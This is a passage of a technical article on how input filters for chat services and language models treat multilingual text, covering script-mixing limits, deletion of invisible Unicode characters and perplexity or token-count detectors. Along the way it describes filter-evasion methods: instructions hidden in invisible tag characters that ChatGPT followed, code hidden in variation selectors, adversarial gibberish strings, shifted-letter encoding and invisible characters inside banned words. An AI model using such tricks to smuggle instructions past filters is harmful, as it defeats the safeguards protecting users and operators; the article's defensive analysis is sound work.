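Latin, Greek and Cyrillic share many letter shapes. The Unicode Consortium notes that Cyrillic developed from a background it shares with Greek, and that some languages written in Cyrillic borrowed letters from Latin. Several common Russian letters look almost identical to Latin ones. If the Moderately Restrictive level allowed Latin with Cyrillic, it would accept "pаypаl" and "Сirсlе", which both mix the two scripts. Devanagari letters mostly hang from a horizontal line and look very different from Latin ones, so allowing Devanagari with Latin gives a forger far fewer lookalikes to use.

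Because the exception applies to whole scripts, it rejects some harmless text and misses some look-alikes. "Скачать" contains ч and ь, which nobody would mistake for Latin letters, yet the phrase still fails. Odia is a recommended script, so the English word "photo" with an Odia look-alike in place of an o would pass as Moderately Restrictive. Struppek and colleagues relied on such a swap.

Strict limits on mixing Cyrillic or Greek with other scripts cause few problems in a domain registry, since a company can usually choose a name in one script. People writing a message have less choice, because the product they are asking about may have only a Latin name.

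### Ordinary reasons to mix scripts

Russian, Greek and Hindi speakers typically write brand names and file formats such as iPhone, YouTube and PDF in Latin letters, even when the rest of the sentence is in their own language.

Unit symbols can mix scripts in any language, including English. The symbol in "10 kΩ", for example, combines Latin k with Greek Ω. Micrograms are harder for a filter to handle because the prefix has two encodings. The micro sign on many keyboards, U+00B5, is classified as Common, so "25 µg" counts as single-script. But if a filter applies NFKC normalization before testing scripts, it replaces the micro sign with the Greek letter mu and can then flag "25 μg" for mixing Latin and Greek.

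People who code-switch often write each language in its usual script. A Hindi speaker may write "मीटिंग cancel हो गई" ("the meeting got cancelled"), and a Russian speaker "завтра deadline" ("the deadline is tomorrow"). Both messages include an English word in Latin script, but the Hindi one is classed as Moderately Restrictive and the Russian one as Minimally Restrictive.

Hashtags can't contain spaces, so a hashtag that uses two scripts mixes them within a single word. A script test therefore can't distinguish a tag that joins a Russian word to a product name in Latin letters from a disguised word.

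Some languages also have more than one script. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin, so a comment in one may quote a headline in the other. Buginese, a language of Sulawesi in Indonesia, has its own traditional script, but most of the Buginese Wikipedia is in Latin, according to Wikimedia's *Split language Buginese (bug) to bug and bug-bugi*. That was a request to separate the site's interface translations, which were in both scripts under one language code.

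Neither the security standard nor Unicode's annex on scripts gives frequencies for any of this. The frequencies would in any case differ between a customer service chat full of product names and a collection of legal texts. An operator can measure them on its own traffic by computing the level of each message in a sample known to be harmless and tabulating the results by language. The table also gives each language's false positive rate.

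Old encodings can distort such a count. In *Response to UNICODE*, a 2025 submission about Balinese, Indonesia's domain registry explains that much Balinese text online consists of ordinary keyboard characters that a special font displays as Balinese letters. The word *abah*, for example, used to be stored as "hb;". Software that counts scripts would record this as Latin text and underestimate how much people write in Balinese script.

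### Testing each word or the whole message

A filter can compute one level for the whole message or test each word separately. The choice matters more as messages get longer. Suppose 2% of the words in honest Russian messages are in Latin letters, and they occur independently. A message of n words then contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for 10 words, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. The 2% is invented, and foreign words tend to cluster in real messages, which would lower these figures. But a whole-message test will still flag long messages much more often than short ones, even if people write both in the same way.

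Testing each word separately removes most of these errors. "Скачать" is all Cyrillic and "PDF" is all Latin, so "Скачать PDF" passes at Single Script. The Hindi, Greek, Amharic and Balinese phrases in the table also pass if the filter applies only the script test.

Word-by-word testing has its own problems. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so the software must either use a program that finds word boundaries or accept the Highly Restrictive level. Korean attaches particles to foreign words, as in PDF를, where 를 marks the object. Amharic attaches prefixes, as in የPDF ("of the PDF"). A threshold of Moderately Restrictive accepts both but rejects the Russian SMSка, which is formed in much the same way.

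Punctuation can cause errors too. When a Persian sentence has a comma after "PDF", a filter that splits text only at spaces tests "PDF،" as one word. The Arabic comma's script set doesn't include Latin, so the filter treats the word as mixed-script. Removing punctuation from the ends of words before the test avoids this.

Word-by-word testing also misses an English sentence with one word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. A whole-message test would flag that sentence, but it would also flag every English message that quotes a Russian word in Cyrillic.

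Considering which letters are involved reduces false positives further. A filter could flag a word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic only if every letter from the less frequent script has a look-alike in the other. It would still flag "Pаypаl", since both Cyrillic letters look Latin, but would allow SMSка because к is not among the near-identical letters. The rule would also flag a Russian word with an accidental Latin c, and an attacker could evade it by including one letter without a look-alike. Its recall therefore needs testing against the substitutions that occur on the service using it.

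The Unicode Consortium suggests another optional check, which tests whether at least one language uses all the letters in an identifier. Its lists of letters by language would make this possible. The check might catch "сігсӀе", since Ukrainian has і but not Ӏ, which is used in languages of the Caucasus. It would miss "ѕсоре", because Macedonian uses all five letters. It could also flag real words in languages that the lists don't cover, which are likely to be those with little data.

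### How browsers display non-Latin domain names

Browsers use script tests for their intended purpose, which is to catch domain names that imitate others. The domain name system was built around ASCII, so non-Latin names are encoded in Punycode, which starts with "xn--". The Russian пример ("example") becomes xn--e1afmkfd. A browser can show visitors the Cyrillic, which Russians can read but which might imitate another name, or the Punycode, which avoids that risk but is meaningless to everyone.

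A separate standard, IDNA2008, determines which characters a domain name may contain. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, explains in *How it Works* (2026) that the standard sorts characters into categories, such as generally valid ones, like é, and ones valid only in certain contexts. A name that satisfies IDNA2008 can still appear in coded form because the browser applies stricter rules to what it displays.

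Mozilla's *isLabelSafe (punycode heuristic) should allow Limited_Use scripts*, a request to change Firefox, lists what Firefox checked for: characters on a blocklist, suspicious combinations of scripts, digits from more than one number system, and characters whose identifier status was not Allowed. Digits can also mislead readers. For example, the Bengali digit four, ৪, looks like an 8.

Firefox applies these checks to each label, the part of a domain name between dots, so a Cyrillic label followed by ".com" does not count as mixed just because the ending is Latin. This is like testing each word of a message rather than the whole message.

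A name entirely in Balinese doesn't mix scripts, but it fails the status check because Balinese is a Limited_Use script. The request argues that low usage "does not seem like a useful heuristic" for deciding when to show the code, and proposes that Firefox accept the Limited_Use type along with Recommended and Inclusion.

A false positive does fairly little harm here, since visitors see an unreadable address but can still open the site. A chat service that blocks a message on the same evidence does more harm. It also has less reason to block, because a message doesn't have to be a unique name that people can recognize at a glance.

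### The dispute over Balinese and Buginese

PANDI, the registry for Indonesia's .id domain, has an obvious interest in domain names in local scripts and has been trying to get Balinese and Buginese upgraded. In October 2024, a panel proposed rules for Balinese domain names (ICANN, 2024). Putri (2024), commenting for PANDI, called the rules crucial for preserving Balinese culture online. But if browsers treat Balinese letters as Restricted, visitors may see only the coded form of these names.

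The Unicode Consortium sorts scripts into three lists. As of Unicode 17, 28 scripts are Recommended, including Devanagari, Ethiopic, Cyrillic and Greek. Another 35 are Limited Use, including Balinese, Javanese, Cherokee and N'Ko, a West African script. The third list, Excluded, contains mostly historic scripts, but also Buginese and traditional Mongolian. A script can be excluded because very few people use it today or because it has unresolved technical problems.

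The test for an upgrade is "widespread everyday common use". In a 2023 Unicode Consortium paper, this means that a community normally writes its language in the script in daily life. If people mostly use another language or script, the proposal needs a detailed argument. Changes are slow, according to the paper, because the rules for top-level domain names depend on these classifications.

Balinese is a difficult case under that test. r12a's *Balinese (draft)* (2022), a reference page on the script, reports that Latin has largely replaced it in everyday writing. For PANDI's first proposal, Unicode's reviewers asked for several kinds of evidence:

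- publications with their main text in Balinese script
- an active online community, such as a Wikipedia in the script
- widespread use on social media
- school materials on subjects other than the script itself.

*Response to UNICODE* offers some evidence on each point. It lists printed books, a website with articles in Balinese script, Facebook groups, Instagram comments and a WhatsApp conversation. But most of the books are religious or literary, and the main online collection consists of digitized manuscripts. The school modules on other subjects, such as mathematics, are still in development. The screenshots show that some people write everyday messages in Balinese, but there are no figures on how many.

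PANDI concedes that Balinese content "currently appears limited" in digital statistics, and blames the old font-based encodings. A Unicode keyboard for Balinese, Tamiang, became publicly available only in 2023, so automatic surveys don't count most earlier text as Balinese. PANDI expects that upgrading the script to Recommended would encourage people to convert this text, which would provide the missing evidence.

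PANDI asked for Buginese to be classified as Recommended but said it would welcome Limited Use. It argued that the script's Excluded status showed that support across operating systems and platforms was still restricted, and that this status was hindering adoption.

In January 2026, Unicode's properties and algorithms group recommended no change to the status of the Balinese or Buginese script (Scherer and Hadley, 2026, *UTC #186 properties feedback & recommendations*). The group reasoned that Balinese letters are already valid in Unicode's default identifiers and that Limited_Use is correct where security matters. It may reconsider once the script is in everyday common use. Buginese has several million speakers, but the group found even less online use of its script than of Balinese. PANDI's evidence included only one website with running text in Buginese script, and all of that site's dated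 pages were from three days in June 2025.

The group calls the claim about adoption "a misunderstanding". People can write, publish and teach in a script that hasn't been approved for secure identifiers. The group holds that the classification has to follow everyday use and cannot be used to create it.

This answer holds for fonts, keyboards and documents, because none of them depends on identifier status. Security is also a reason for caution. The Consortium has not prioritized searching Limited Use scripts for look-alikes, so an upgrade could admit confusable pairs that nobody has listed. The group also doesn't seem to single out Indonesian scripts. Bopomofo is widely used, but it has been Limited Use since Unicode 17 because people mostly use it for education.

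PANDI has a stronger case on domain names, where the status can directly affect what users see. Other developers also use the lists. *C Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39 v2*, a proposal for the programming language C, would forbid all Limited Use scripts in the names programmers choose, and it mentions Balinese. Each decision may be reasonable for security, but together they make the script less useful on computers.

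Classifications can also change for characters in scripts that are already Recommended. Unicode Consortium's *Review of Identifier_Type for existing characters* (2025) covers more than a thousand characters in these scripts that may not deserve the status. Some are probably obsolete or technical, and others uncommon. Unicode Consortium's *Factors used in determining the Identifier_Type of characters* (2025) explains that a character most readers wouldn't recognize is a poor choice for identifiers. A filter that follows the list could therefore block a rare Latin or Cyrillic letter that a small language needs, even though the script remains Recommended.

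Limited_Use status is evidence of how many people use a script, not of whether a particular writer is hiding something. A message filter that rejects Restricted characters will block a message in Balinese script even if it contains no Latin letters or look-alikes. The filter's logs will then contain few accepted messages in that script, so the rule could easily seem harmless.

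## Removing invisible characters

Some characters take up no room on the page but affect the text around them. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, they influence where lines and words break, which letter shapes a font uses, and how left-to-right and right-to-left text is ordered.

Invisible characters can disguise a banned word or hide a message, so many filters delete them all, which takes one line of code. This rarely harms English text, but in other languages it can change a word's meaning, misspell it, or change only how it looks. Purely visual damage matters less when the filter cleans a chatbot's input than when a site publishes the cleaned text, because the model processes tokens rather than displayed text, although the deletion does change those tokens.

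### Zero-width spaces

Thai, Khmer and Burmese normally have no visible spaces between words. The zero-width space, U+200B, can mark a word boundary where software may break a line. If a filter deletes it, the text looks the same except that some lines may break in the middle of a word. Software that needs the boundaries, such as a filter that matches whole words, has to estimate where they are.

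*Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that deletes zero-width spaces when cleaning the text of 983,004 scanned volumes from Harvard Library, in about 250 languages. Text-recognition software had inserted these characters inconsistently, so they were mostly noise. That reason doesn't apply to a Khmer message whose writer typed them on purpose. A filter can safely delete them from English or Russian text.

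The pipeline also deletes U+FEFF, which programs put at the start of a file to signal its encoding. It has no use in the middle of a message.

### The non-joiner in Persian

Most Persian letters connect to their neighbors, and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) separates two of them without splitting the word. *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (Merchant, Kakolu Ramarao and Tang, 2025) lists its main uses, including plural endings, verb prefixes, the object marker and compound nouns, so the character occurs in some of the most common Persian words.

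| Meaning | With the non-joiner | After deletion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a letter" | نامه‌ای | نامهای | Now means "names of" |
| "I want" | می‌خواهم | میخواهم | Common informal spelling |
| "houses" | خانه‌ها | خانهها | Misspelled and harder to read |
| "bookseller" | کتاب‌فروش | کتابفروش | Common alternative spelling |

Deletion usually changes only the spelling. Merchant and colleagues note that informal writers often leave the non-joiner out or type a space instead, so a model's web training data probably contains many such spellings. Deletion is riskier in a word like "a letter", where it produces a different, correctly spelled word and leaves the model no sign that a character is missing.

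*Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (Baktash, Dawodi and Ahmadi, 2026) presents AfStress, a corpus of 737 descriptions of stressful experiences in Dari, the Persian of Afghanistan. The non-joiner appeared in 38% of them, even though half the texts had no more than 96 characters. A filter that blocked every message with a non-joiner would have stopped about 280 of the descriptions. The respondents were mostly young women recruited online, so the share may differ among other writers. It is probably higher in edited prose, which uses the character more consistently.

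Blocking Persian messages that contain a non-joiner would barely change a service's overall false positive rate. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) report in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that Persian was the main language of 0.70% of pages in a July 2026 crawl of the web. If a service had the same share of Persian messages, and 38% of those contained a non-joiner, blocking that 38% would add less than 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate.

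Baktash and colleagues recommend replacing the non-joiner with an ordinary space before tokenization, because tokenizers that don't expect the non-joiner split words in the wrong places. For Persian this is better than deleting it, because the space keeps the letters apart and produces a spelling that many people already use. It would be a poor rule to apply to every language, since in some scripts the space would cut a word in two.

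The same corpus shows how easily encoding mistakes go unnoticed. Arabic and Persian use different code points for the letters kaf and ya, although the two versions look alike in most positions. Because of this mismatch, six of the columns for reported emotions and problems contained only zeros, including the one for school closures, which 442 people had reported. The software gave no error message, and Baktash and colleagues had to standardize the letters and derive the labels again. NFC and NFKC would not have helped, because neither merges these letters.

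A filter that strips non-joiners from messages but not from its list of banned Persian words can also fail unnoticed, because it would miss the banned words spelled with non-joiners and log fewer violations.

### Joiners in Indic scripts and emoji

In a discussion of web standards, asmusf (2017) recalls that the non-joiner and the zero-width joiner (U+200D) began as controls for Arabic script. Unicode later extended them to the scripts of South Asia. In these scripts a consonant normally carries a vowel, which a sign called a virama removes. The font then often merges the consonant with the next one into a combined shape called a conjunct. A non-joiner after the virama prevents the merger, and a joiner requests a particular joined form.

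The Unicode Consortium gives the example of the Malayalam word for "eyewitness", ദൃക്‌സാക്ഷി, which has a non-joiner between its second and third consonants. If the non-joiner is removed, these consonants can merge into a conjunct that is wrong in this word. Readers can still work out the meaning, so this is a spelling error. Replacing the non-joiner with a space would be worse because it would split the word.

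Sinhala needs the joiner to write "Sri Lanka", ශ්‍රී ලංකා. Deleting it breaks up the first syllable and produces what the Consortium calls an unacceptable appearance, although the name stays legible if only the visible space is deleted. A cleaning function that deletes U+200B to U+200D, like the one in the *enclawed* gateway, would misspell the country's name.

In Bengali, deleting a zero-width joiner can change how a word is pronounced. The loanword র‍্যালি, "rally", has a joiner between its first consonant and the virama. Without the joiner, the r moves above the next letter as a small hook, and the word reads roughly as "ryali".

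Hindi is usually less sensitive to the removal of joiners and non-joiners. A display test from the free-software project KDE uses the consonants क and ष, which normally merge into क्ष. Inserting a joiner makes the first consonant appear as a half-letter, while a non-joiner keeps it whole with a visible virama. All three versions have the same letters and sound, so deleting either character changes only the display.

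Many emoji also depend on the joiner. The emoji for a woman who works in technology consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop. If a filter deletes the joiner, the reader sees a woman and a laptop side by side.

### Direction marks and overrides

Arabic and Hebrew run right to left, but English words and numbers inside them run left to right. Software works out the order on screen from the characters themselves. Punctuation has no direction of its own, so the software sometimes puts it in the wrong place.

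If an Arabic sentence mentions the programming language C++, the plus signs may appear on the wrong side, as "++C". An invisible left-to-right mark, U+200E, after the second plus fixes this. A phone number such as 555-1234 after an Arabic word can appear as "1234-555", and putting the same mark before the number prevents this. Deleting the mark doesn't change the order in which the other characters are stored, so a language model still receives the right number. But if a moderation system strips the mark from a comment before publishing it, readers will see the wrong number.

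Other direction controls, called embeddings and overrides (U+202A to U+202E), affect all the text that follows until another character ends them. An override can make ordinary English appear backwards. Ullrich (2025), in *Unicode*, warns that someone reviewing a program may see its code in a different order from the one the computer executes. A human moderator could likewise see a message in a different order from the one the model receives.

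The Unicode Consortium's rules for the display name in an email address allow the left-to-right mark, the right-to-left mark (U+200F) and the similar Arabic letter mark (U+061C). They forbid controls that stay in force, because those could rearrange text outside the name. They also suggest that email programs surround each part of the address with isolates (U+2066 to U+2069), newer controls that keep the direction of one stretch of text from affecting the rest. Someone who copies text from an app that uses isolates may therefore unknowingly paste them into a message.

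### Tag characters and the British flags

Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) include an invisible version of each basic Latin letter, digit and punctuation mark. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text. Cisco, which sells security software, says their only legitimate use now is in certain flag emoji. It also reports that in January 2024 the researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT could read and follow instructions written in them.

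The emoji for the flag of England consists of a black flag, the tag letters g, b, e, n and g, and a tag that ends the sequence. The emoji for Scotland and Wales use the same structure with their own codes. Deleting the tags turns all three into the same black flag, which changes the meaning of messages that rely on them, such as one giving the score of a match between England and Scotland.

Like AWS, Cisco publishes code that deletes this range but keeps the joiners, and it warns of the effect on flags. Cisco also offers a detection rule that triggers when a certain byte pattern occurs more than ten times. Each of the three flags contains six tag characters, so a message with two of these flags triggers the rule. The pattern also matches 240 invisible characters that select variants of Chinese characters, so a long list of Japanese names could trigger the rule.

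The AWS Java code for removing tag characters also deletes about 2,000 rare Chinese characters, as well as U+1D800 and hundreds of characters after it, which belong to SignWriting, a script for sign languages. AWS doesn't mention this side effect, and a test on English messages would not reveal it. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and deleting one character can bring stray halves together to form another. The code therefore repeats the deletion until nothing changes, and also removes stray halves. But its test for a stray half looks only at the last four hexadecimal digits of each code point, so it also matches these SignWriting and Chinese characters. The Python version doesn't have this fault.

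A more careful filter would keep a tag sequence only if it follows a black flag, spells one of the three codes and ends with a cancel tag. This preserves the flags and prevents anyone from hiding a sentence in tag characters.

### Variation selectors

A variation selector follows a character and specifies which version of it to display. U+FE0F turns a plain text heart into a colored emoji. In Japanese, a selector can distinguish two forms of 葛, a character used in family and place names. Traditional Mongolian has its own selectors for letter shapes that the surrounding letters don't determine.

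Deleting a variation selector usually changes only how the preceding character looks. People whose names require a particular form of that character may still regard the result as a misspelling, especially on an official document.

Ullrich describes the Glass Worm attack, which used long runs of variation selectors to hide program code in extensions for a popular code editor. Ordinary text has no such runs, because each selector modifies the character before it. A filter can therefore keep a single selector after a character that has listed variants and delete the rest. To do this, it needs the full list of selectors, including the 240 for Chinese characters and four for Mongolian that Ullrich's count of sixteen leaves out.

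### Deleting by category or by character

Some filters use Unicode's categories to decide what to delete. The *DeBERTa-ConPara* pipeline deletes every character in the "format" category, which includes the joiners, direction controls and tags. *The Unicode Code Points and Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA)* (Faltstrom, 2010) points out that this category also includes several visible signs, such as the Arabic mark for the end of a Quranic verse. It excludes the variation selectors, which are invisible but which Unicode classifies as combining marks. A filter that relied on this category alone would delete visible text and leave characters that can hide a message.

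Lowry-Duda and colleagues instead decided separately for each invisible character whether to remove it. Their pipeline keeps the joiner and non-joiner because these "carry semantic meaning" in Arabic, Persian and Indic scripts. It also makes a temporary copy of the text to find duplicates. That copy is heavily simplified, with plain quotation marks and NFKC normalization, but it still keeps both characters.

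The pipeline can keep these characters wherever they occur, because old books weren't written to evade a filter. A chat service can't keep them all, because someone could put a non-joiner in the middle of a banned English word. Like look-alike letters, stray invisible characters can also hurt honest writers, as when the AI-text detectors flagged nearly every human text containing them. The service needs to distinguish a non-joiner in a Persian plural from one in an English word.

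### Allowing joiners only in context

The Unicode Consortium and Faltstrom offer rules for this, both written for identifiers. Since version 15.0, Unicode's General Security Profile has excluded the joiner and non-joiner by default. The Consortium warns, however, that a blanket exclusion makes it impossible to write common words correctly in some languages. Software that makes an exception should accept the characters only in these contexts:

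- **Non-joiner between connecting letters:** the letter before it normally connects to the next letter, and the letter after it normally connects to the previous one. Vowel marks may come between them.
- **Non-joiner after a virama:** the sequence is a letter, a virama, the non-joiner and another letter.
- **Joiner after a virama:** the sequence is a letter, a virama and the joiner, with no vowel sign directly after it.

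The sequence must also be in NFC and use a single script, apart from characters that several scripts share.

The Persian نامه‌ای ("a letter") passes because the ه before the non-joiner normally connects to the next letter, and the ا after it connects to the previous one. The string "pay", U+200C, "pal" fails because Latin letters don't connect this way and the string has no virama. Faltstrom's standard for domain names gives the same two results. It rejects the joiner and the non-joiner by default, but accepts either one after a virama, and also accepts the non-joiner between connecting letters.

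Josefsson (2011), in *U+200C rule*, noticed an ambiguity in Faltstrom's version. Software that searches a whole name for one valid non-joiner might accept the name even if another is invalid. A filter should therefore check each occurrence separately.

The Consortium acknowledges that its rules still allow some characters that have no visible effect. For example, Tamil needs a joining control in only one specific case, but the rules accept it in many others. The rules also reject some sequences in which the control changes how the text looks, including any with a joiner before the virama. The Consortium is unsure whether identifiers need these sequences, but Bengali messages do. The Bengali word for "rally" has a joiner before the virama, so a filter for messages should also allow that pattern.

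Legitimate Persian text can also fail. Some writers type a non-joiner where it has no visible effect, such as after ر and other letters that never connect to the next letter, or between a Latin abbreviation and a Persian ending, as in the Persian for "PDFs". Readers notice nothing if a filter deletes the misplaced character, but a filter that blocks the whole message stops legitimate text over a harmless typing habit. Emoji fail too and need a separate list of valid sequences.

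Context rules can't stop someone from putting a non-joiner in a banned Persian word where the rules allow one. As with folding, keyword matching should therefore use a copy of the message, with all invisible characters removed from both the copy and the word list. Persian words that differ only in their non-joiners, such as those for "a letter" and "names of", will then match each other, which may cause an occasional false positive.

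The table gives a reasonable default for text that goes on to a model or to other readers.

| Characters | What deletion changes | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space, U+200B | Line breaks and word boundaries in Thai, Khmer and Burmese | Keep in those scripts, delete elsewhere |
| U+FEFF | Nothing in a message | Delete |
| Non-joiner, U+200C | Spelling and sometimes meaning in Persian; spelling in Malayalam | Keep in context |
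| Joiner, U+200D | Spelling in Sinhala and Bengali; display in Hindi; many emoji | Keep in context |
| Direction marks, U+200E, U+200F, U+061C | Display of mixed Arabic or Hebrew and English | Keep |
| Embeddings and overrides, U+202A–U+202E | Display | Delete |
| Isolates, U+2066–U+2069 | Display | Keep if properly closed |
| Tag characters, U+E0000–U+E007F | Meaning of three flags | Keep in valid flags only |
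| Variation selectors | Display of emoji, Mongolian letters and some Japanese names | Keep one after a character with listed variants |

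## Flagging text that looks statistically unusual

Unlike folding, script limits and deletion, statistical filters don't rely on lists of characters. They measure how well a language model predicts a text, or how many pieces a tokenizer cuts it into, and flag anything too far from normal. This usually catches random-looking attack strings. But what counts as normal depends on the text developers used to build the model or tokenizer. If most of it was English, an ordinary message in Swahili or Amharic can look abnormal too.

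### Whole-text and sliding-window filters

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If the n tokens of a text have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity of the text is:

PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

Interest in these filters grew in 2023, after researchers published an automatic way to find gibberish-looking strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 prompts containing such strings and scored them with GPT-2, an older model trained mostly on English. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

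The simplest filter flags a message if its overall perplexity exceeds a threshold. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested a windowed version, which scores the text in chunks of ten tokens and flags it if any chunk exceeds the threshold. This version can catch a short strange string inside a long ordinary message.

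Suppose an operator sets the threshold at 100 because no English message in its sample scored higher. The scoring model predicts Swahili poorly. The Swahili sentence in the table means "Where is the pharmacy?", and all the probabilities are invented.

| Sentence | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the nearest pharmacy? | 0.01, 0.5, 0.4, 0.05, 0.02, 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 |
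| Duka la dawa liko wapi? | 0.001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.01, 0.002, 0.01, 0.005, 0.01, 0.002, 0.5 | 10⁻²² | 158 |

The English question has six tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. The tokenizer splits four of the five Swahili words in two, which gives ten tokens, and the model assigns most of them a low probability. The filter passes the English question and blocks the Swahili one.

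Code-switching is a bigger problem for the windowed filter than for one that scores the whole message. If the Swahili sentence follows 100 tokens of English with a perplexity of 10, and the Swahili tokens keep the same probabilities, the whole message scores only 13 and passes. A window that covers the Swahili sentence still scores 158, so the windowed filter blocks the message.

### When an unfamiliar script looks predictable

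Perplexity isn't always higher in a language the model knows poorly. If a tokenizer has no entry for a letter, it may split the letter into bytes, the units computers use to store text. Each Devanagari letter takes three bytes. The first is always the same, and the second has only two possible values, so a model can guess both fairly easily without knowing any Hindi. If it gives the three bytes probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 4.8, lower than that of the English sentence.

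*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measured a related effect in 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of each other. Perplexity fell as the number of tokens rose (rank correlation −0.93), so differences in perplexity largely reflected how finely the tokenizer split the text. A perplexity threshold set on English text can therefore be too strict for one language and too lax for another.

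The direction matters because some filters flag low perplexity. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a manual page for its Guardrails software, describes two rules that use a version of GPT-2:

- **Perplexity at the edges.** In messages of more than 20 words, the rule scores the beginning and the end, and flags the message if either exceeds 1,845.65.
- **Length divided by perplexity.** The rule flags any message with a result above 89.79, so it targets long, predictable text.

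If the second rule counts length in characters, English text with a perplexity of 10 triggers it at about 900 characters. Hindi text split into bytes, with a perplexity of 4.8, triggers it at about 430. Either rule could therefore produce extra false positives for a language, depending on how the tokenizer handles that language.

The first rule counts words by the spaces between them, so it may skip a long Thai or Japanese message that contains few spaces. This avoids false positives but also leaves those messages without the rule's protection.

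NVIDIA intends both rules for English only and warns of "significantly more false positives on non-English text, including code". It gives no figure.

### How unevenly tokenizers split languages

The standard measure of this disparity is the tokenization premium, which Petrov and colleagues used in 2023. It is the number of tokens in a sentence divided by the number in its English translation, averaged over many sentences. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Multilingual BERT, another older model, needs fewer than half as many tokens for Shan as for English. The low count probably doesn't mean the model handles Shan well, because it replaces any word containing unknown letters with a single placeholder.

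Newer tokenizers still show large gaps. In the table, the figures for Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, come from *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), those for Bengali from *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), and those for N'Ko and Hausa from *The African Language Tax* (2026). The studies used different texts and methods, so small differences mean little.

| Language | Script | Tokenizer | Tokens compared with English |
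|---|---|---|---|
| Odia | Odia | Qwen3 | 9.8× |
| Burmese | Burmese | Qwen3 | 9.0× |
| N'Ko | N'Ko | GPT-4o | 8.9× |
| Bengali | Bengali | Qwen2.5 | about 4.5× |
| Bengali | Bengali | GPT-4o | 1.6× |
| Hindi | Devanagari | Qwen3 | 4.5× |
| Persian | Arabic | Qwen3 | 2.6× |
| Vietnamese | Latin | Qwen3 | 1.4× |
| Hausa | Latin | GPT-4o | 1.35× |

Script only partly explains why some languages need more tokens than others for the same text. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Yoruba had the highest premium of any language with GPT-4o's tokenizer, although it uses Latin letters. Its accents may be part of the reason.

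High token counts can also come from a tokenizer's rules rather than a lack of data. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokenizer that used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word, however much Nepali text its developers added. It had inherited a rule from GPT-2 that ends a chunk wherever a run of letters ends. Unicode classifies Devanagari vowel signs as marks rather than letters, so the rule split Nepali words at every vowel sign. GPT-4o's tokenizer already uses a rule that allows for marks.

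The gaps are also changing. *Defragmenting Language Models* finds lower ratios for several languages in Qwen3.5 than in Qwen3. An operator therefore has to measure the tokenizer it uses, and measure again when it changes models.

### Rules based on length and token counts

A length limit counted in tokens allows far fewer words in some languages than in others. At the rates *The African Language Tax* measured for GPT-4o's tokenizer, 1,000 tokens hold about 820 words of English and 92 of N'Ko. Amharic and Tigrinya need 6 to 10 tokens per word with most tokenizers, so the same limit holds roughly 100 to 170 words. An operator that sets such a limit to stop padded attack prompts will also cut off ordinary letters and documents in these languages.

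Token counts also affect a remedy that worked well in English. Alon and Kamfonas noticed that harmless prompts with very high perplexity were often short, while the attack prompts were long. They trained a classifier on both perplexity and length in tokens, and it flagged far fewer harmless prompts. But a short Amharic question can have as many tokens as a long English one. If its perplexity is also high, the classifier is more likely to flag it as an attack.

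Other filters use only how the tokenizer splits the text. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) propose dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens. Encoded text, such as English with every letter shifted three places, breaks into more, shorter tokens than plain text. In their example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after the shift, so the ratio falls from 4.8 to 2.1. On about 20,000 English prompts and encoded versions of them, thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 separated the two with more than 99% accuracy.

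Zychlinski and Kainan report a "sharp drop" in performance when they add ordinary Chinese and Arabic text. Even an efficient tokenizer doesn't solve this. According to *Tokka-Bench* (2026), the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 uses 0.37 tokens per Thai character, or 2.7 characters per token. This is below the threshold of 2.81 for that tokenizer, so the filter would flag average Thai text. Chinese text could hardly ever reach the threshold, because most Chinese words have only one or two characters.

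Their solution is to run a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which usually breaks a non-Latin letter into several pieces. If the software turns each piece back into text separately, the pieces add up to more characters than the original had, so the filter can identify non-Latin text and exempt it. The exemption should prevent most of the false positives on Chinese and Arabic, but it also prevents the filter from detecting encoded text in those languages. Zychlinski and Kainan left such text out of their study because they knew of no solid evidence that such attacks succeed.

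Gibberish detectors are usually trained classifiers, and they can make mistakes even in English. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) ran the gibberish scanner from the LLM-Guard toolkit on harmless prompts built from three English question sets. At the default threshold, it flagged between 0% and 12.4% of the prompts, depending on the question set and prompt format. The rate was highest for medical questions in the simplest format. When the prompts asked the model to reason in steps, the scanner flagged none of the medical ones, so the wording around a question can affect the result as much as the question itself.

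### Tests on legitimate text

Jain and colleagues ran their filters on ordinary English instructions from the AlpacaEval collection. They had set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmless instructions that passed.

| Scoring model | Whole-text filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.9% | 85.2% |
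| Falcon | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| ChatGLM | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| MPT | 92.4% | 92.9% |
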